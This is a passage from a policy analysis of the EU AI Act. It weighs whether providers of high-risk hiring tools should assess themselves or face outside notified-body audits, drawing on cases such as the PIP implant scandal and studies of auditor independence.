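The Commission also plans to revise the New Legislative Framework. The revision could change the general rules for notified bodies, but providers of hiring tools would still assess themselves unless lawmakers also amended Article 43 of the AI Act or the Commission used its power under paragraph 6 of that article.

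## What do critics object to, and how good are the replies?

Most critics want outsiders to check more AI systems before they go on sale. They mainly argue that a provider has a financial interest in passing its own system, and defenders of the Act can only partly answer this. But an outside checker, called a notified body, also has a reason to be lenient, because the provider usually chooses and pays it. Other critics think the rules already burden companies too much, whoever does the checking.

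### Providers judge their own systems

Hartmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Addressing the regulatory gap* that internal control amounts to what auditors call a first-party audit. Suppose a company finds during its assessment that its hiring tool rejects too many older applicants. It can postpone the sale and pay to fix the tool, or decide that the rejection rate is acceptable. The managers who make this choice may also have sales targets to meet, and no outsider has to see the evidence before the sale.

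In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a policy paper from Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) consider the risk of such conflicts of interest high. They want the German government to press for a delegated act requiring third-party audits of the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, though in their summary they ask for such audits only where internal assessment is "insufficient". Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a certification company that could gain business from compulsory audits.

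Berendt and colleagues cite two cases as evidence. The first is an algorithm that Rotterdam used to detect welfare fraud, which they say disproportionately targeted people on low incomes. The second is a US lawsuit against the software company Workday over a tool that screens job applicants. In the 2025 ruling they cite, the court only let an age discrimination claim go ahead as a collective action. It did not decide whether the tool discriminates, though Berendt and colleagues write as if a court had confirmed that it disadvantaged people by race, age and disability.

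The Rotterdam case shows that outsiders can uncover harm that internal checks missed or did not disclose. It is weak evidence of how often internal checks fail, since biases that companies fix before sale rarely make the news. Journalists examined the Rotterdam system after the city had started using it, and no certifier was involved. The case therefore supports giving outsiders access to systems and data at least as much as it supports certification before sale.

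*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes a trial that gives a better idea of what self-assessment can achieve. The researchers rebuilt the emotion recognition software from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression, then assessed it with a questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The original data contained too little information on race and age to measure fairness. After the researchers changed the data and improved the model, it became more accurate and met the questionnaire's criteria for reliability and fairness. They did not examine the other four areas the questionnaire covers.

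The trial also revealed a weakness of Annex VI, which does not require new tests. Technical tests uncovered reliability problems that a review of documents could have missed. The researchers also had no product to sell, so their result shows what a conscientious provider can do, but a company trying to meet a launch date might be less thorough.

The usual reply to the conflict-of-interest objection is that a provider knows its system best and risks a fine if it gets the assessment wrong. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) gives this reply some support. Internal auditors can influence a system while colleagues are still building it, whereas external auditors often lack access to the company's internal processes. But internal auditors are more likely to collude with the people they audit. The threat of a fine deters providers only if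 an authority is likely to discover the breach.

### What became of the early demands

Critics raised the conflict of interest soon after the Commission published its draft in April 2021. In a joint opinion that June, the board of national data protection authorities (EDPB) and the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions (EDPS) asked for third-party assessment of high-risk AI as a general rule (EDPB and EDPS, 2021). They conceded that data protection law has no such requirement for risky data processing, but argued that nobody yet fully understood the risks of AI. The Commission had treated the field's immaturity as a reason against such a rule, because too few people knew how to audit AI.

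The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, recommended third-party assessment for all high-risk AI. *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI* (Micklitz and Sartor, 2024) reports strong resistance from civil society to self-certification, citing BEUC, the European consumer organisation. Lawmakers kept self-assessment, though they met some of the critics' other demands.

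| Demand in 2021 | Who made it | What lawmakers did |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party assessment of high-risk AI in general | EDPB and EDPS | Refused, but let the Commission extend Annex VII later |
| An outside audit of data protection compliance before the CE marking | EDPB and EDPS | Required only a statement by the provider in its declaration of conformity |
| A way to examine the source code of systems in sensitive areas | EDPB and EDPS | Gave authorities access if documents and data prove insufficient |
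| Public disclosure of how providers assess their systems, or ad hoc independent audits of their quality management | Mökander and colleagues | Created a public database with short descriptions, but required no such audits |
| Workable requirements in place of data sets "free of errors" | Mökander and colleagues | Added "to the best extent possible" |
| A clear period for keeping a system's logs | Mökander and colleagues | Set a minimum of six months |

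### Technical standards and fundamental rights

A laboratory test cannot settle whether a hiring tool discriminates unlawfully, because that is partly a legal question. Under EU law, a seemingly neutral requirement that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can show that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a warehouse job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have a forklift licence. A tool that shortlists everyone with a licence treats all licence holders alike, but it selects 50% of the men and only 30% of the women. To equalise these rates, it would have to reject some licence holders or accept applicants without a licence. A technical standard can specify how to calculate the rates, but not whether this job requires a licence.

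*Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) places fundamental rights and technical standards in "very different conceptual spheres", yet the Act relies on harmonised standards. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) predicted that, because of this reliance, the real rule-making would take place in the standards bodies, where industry lobbying is common. Lawmakers kept this system, so the criticism also applies to the adopted Act.

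According to Berendt and colleagues, large companies dominate the committees because taking part requires money and technical expertise. Consumer groups and trade unions can comment on drafts at European level but have no vote. Article 40 requires participants to "seek" a balanced representation of interests but does not guarantee it. The Commission also issued its request for the AI standards in May 2023, before the Act's rules on consultation existed.

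Micklitz and Sartor also criticize the Act for tying its requirements to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", the least demanding of three levels that technical law traditionally uses. If most providers of hiring tools test poorly for bias, a provider could argue that poor testing is the state of the art.

Defenders can point to several limits on the committees' power. *It's complicated* (2025), an analysis of fairness and discrimination law, says that the committees have considerable discretion but must stay within the law. The Commission reviews each standard before it takes legal effect. Parliament and the member states cannot veto a standard, but they can formally object, and the Commission then decides on the objection. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of evidence but leaves the legal duty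 in place, so following a standard does not settle whether a provider has complied. An employer whose tool follows every standard can still lose a discrimination case, because the presumption covers only the AI Act.

These safeguards matter most once a dispute has begun. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination must still find evidence against a system that authorities presume is compliant. Notified bodies would not solve this problem, since they would normally assess a hiring tool against the same standards. Giving equality bodies and civil society more influence over the drafting of those standards would address it more directly, and Berendt and colleagues recommend public funding for this.

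### Outside checks in the wrong places

Micklitz and Sartor see a paradox in how the Act distributes outside checks. Notified bodies examine AI that companies add to familiar products such as lifts, but have almost no role in new stand-alone systems, which are more likely to cause psychological or economic harm and to infringe fundamental rights. The EU's practical reply is that certifiers already existed for products but not for hiring tools. That explains why the Act started with this arrangement but is a weak reason to keep it permanently.

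For each product law in Section A of Annex I, Jacobs and colleagues listed the product categories and marked every assessment procedure a manufacturer may choose. They found that each module of the 2008 framework was available for at least some products, including several modules with no audit of the manufacturer's quality management.

The authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of certifiers and would probably have more work if the law required more certificates. The article carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the body's views. Its main findings concern the wording of laws, so readers can verify them regardless of the authors' interests.

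Critics object that Annex VI requires the provider to assess its quality management system only once. Jacobs and colleagues consider a single inspection inconclusive for AI that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque. For example, a hiring tool might learn from employers' decisions about whom to interview. If employers mostly interview the people it ranks highly, the tool learns from its own rankings, and a small bias can grow. For similar reasons, Berendt and colleagues want compulsory outside re-audits, which they compare to regular vehicle inspections.

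The critics have the stronger case here. The provider's own monitoring cannot replace such audits, because a provider that neglects its monitoring is also unlikely to find and report the problems that result.

The paper's criticism of Article 43(3) is out of date. The paper appeared in July 2026, but the journal had accepted it in March, so it addresses the Commission's proposal. The adopted text closes the gaps the paper describes.

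The exemption for most custom-made medical devices remains, and it covers even software that medical device law puts in the highest risk class. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs a diagnosis, where a wrong decision could kill the patient. They think lawmakers probably did not intend this and call for urgent correction. The practical effect may be small, since a device counts as custom-made only if someone makes it on prescription for a particular patient. A diagnostic program sold to many hospitals does not qualify.

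A broader gap affects products that needed no outside check before AI was added, because AI in them does not become high-risk by the product route. Adding AI can make such a product more dangerous, as the Act's preamble states for machinery and medical devices. Some product laws require outside checks for certain kinds of AI, but Jacobs and colleagues found no comparable rule in most product laws.

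### Do notified bodies do better?

The best-known failure of a notified body involved breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the required medical-grade material. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the company's quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and did not inspect business records or have the implants tested. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010.

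Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old medical device law to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. But they had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Under the ruling, national law determines when a notified body must compensate patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. In France, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but one in Paris found it negligent in 2021.

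The EU has since tightened medical device law to require unannounced audits at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but, as Micklitz and Sartor note, does not say whether the notified body must announce them. The annex also lets the body test the AI system, but PIP's certifier failed to use powers it already had. Self-assessment would not have stopped PIP either, since the company was deceiving its certifier.

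Larson and Jordan's comparison of toy recalls is more favourable to outside checks. The United States requires independent testing of children's toys, while the EU lets most manufacturers declare compliance themselves. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. Part of this difference could come from stricter EU limits on chemicals or from more active EU inspectors, who would find more faults. Toys also differ from hiring tools because a laboratory can test them for lead or small parts against fixed limits. The study is therefore moderate evidence that independent testing helps where the criteria are clear, but weak evidence that it would help with AI.

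An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they check don't choose or pay them. Factories there had hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

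The AI Act already uses part of this design for systems under the AI Office. The Commission appoints their notified body, but the provider still pays it. Extending the Annex VII procedure to hiring or credit scoring while letting providers choose their assessor would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it. Berendt and colleagues accept that outside audits offer no absolute guarantee, and note that experts disagree over whether an auditor the company pays can count as independent.

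### The complaint that the rules ask too much

Raposo makes the opposite objection, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and thinks the Digital Omnibus mainly gave the EU more time. On this view, compulsory assessment by notified bodies would add fees and delays to requirements that are already excessive.

Whether the requirements are excessive depends on how much harm they prevent, which nobody can measure before the requirements take effect. Raposo's complaint is also compatible with some objections to self-assessment. Mökander and colleagues warned in 2021 that if companies could not put requirements into practice, they would treat them as a box-ticking exercise. Clearer requirements would lower providers' costs and make it harder for careless providers to pass their own systems.

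### Other ways to check AI systems

A public authority could approve high-risk AI systems before they are sold, as authorities do for medicines. Companies might still pay fees, but they could not switch to a more lenient assessor. The Act already gives market surveillance authorities this role for biometric systems used in policing, immigration and asylum. Extending it to all of Annex III would require far more staff than the Commission planned for. The authority might also be reluctant to act against a system it had approved.

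Berendt and colleagues also recommend audits that include affected people. The Act does not require providers to consult these people about risks, and it does not require consultation in the fundamental rights impact assessment that public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score borrowers, must carry out before use. A carer who has spent several years out of work might ask how a hiring tool treats gaps in a CV, which its developers may have overlooked. But participants would need data from the provider to find out how often a problem occurs, and someone would have to decide who speaks for the applicants. The paper proposes publicly funded pilots, which would be a sensible way to test whether such audits work.

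Inspecting systems at random would require fewer assessors than certifying every one. Mökander and colleagues suggested having independent third parties conduct ad hoc audits of providers' quality management. Market surveillance authorities can already make unannounced visits, and Micklitz and Sartor propose that the Commission give notified bodies the same power.

If an authority inspected 5% of hiring tools at random each year, each tool would have about a 23% chance of being inspected at least once in five years. A company with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000 for breaching a provider's obligations, so its expected fine over that period would be at most about €14,000, roughly twice the Commission's estimate of the cost of making one system comply. However, an authority would rarely impose the maximum, and an inspector might miss the breach. For many small companies,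 an order to take the tool off the market would probably be a stronger deterrent than the fine.
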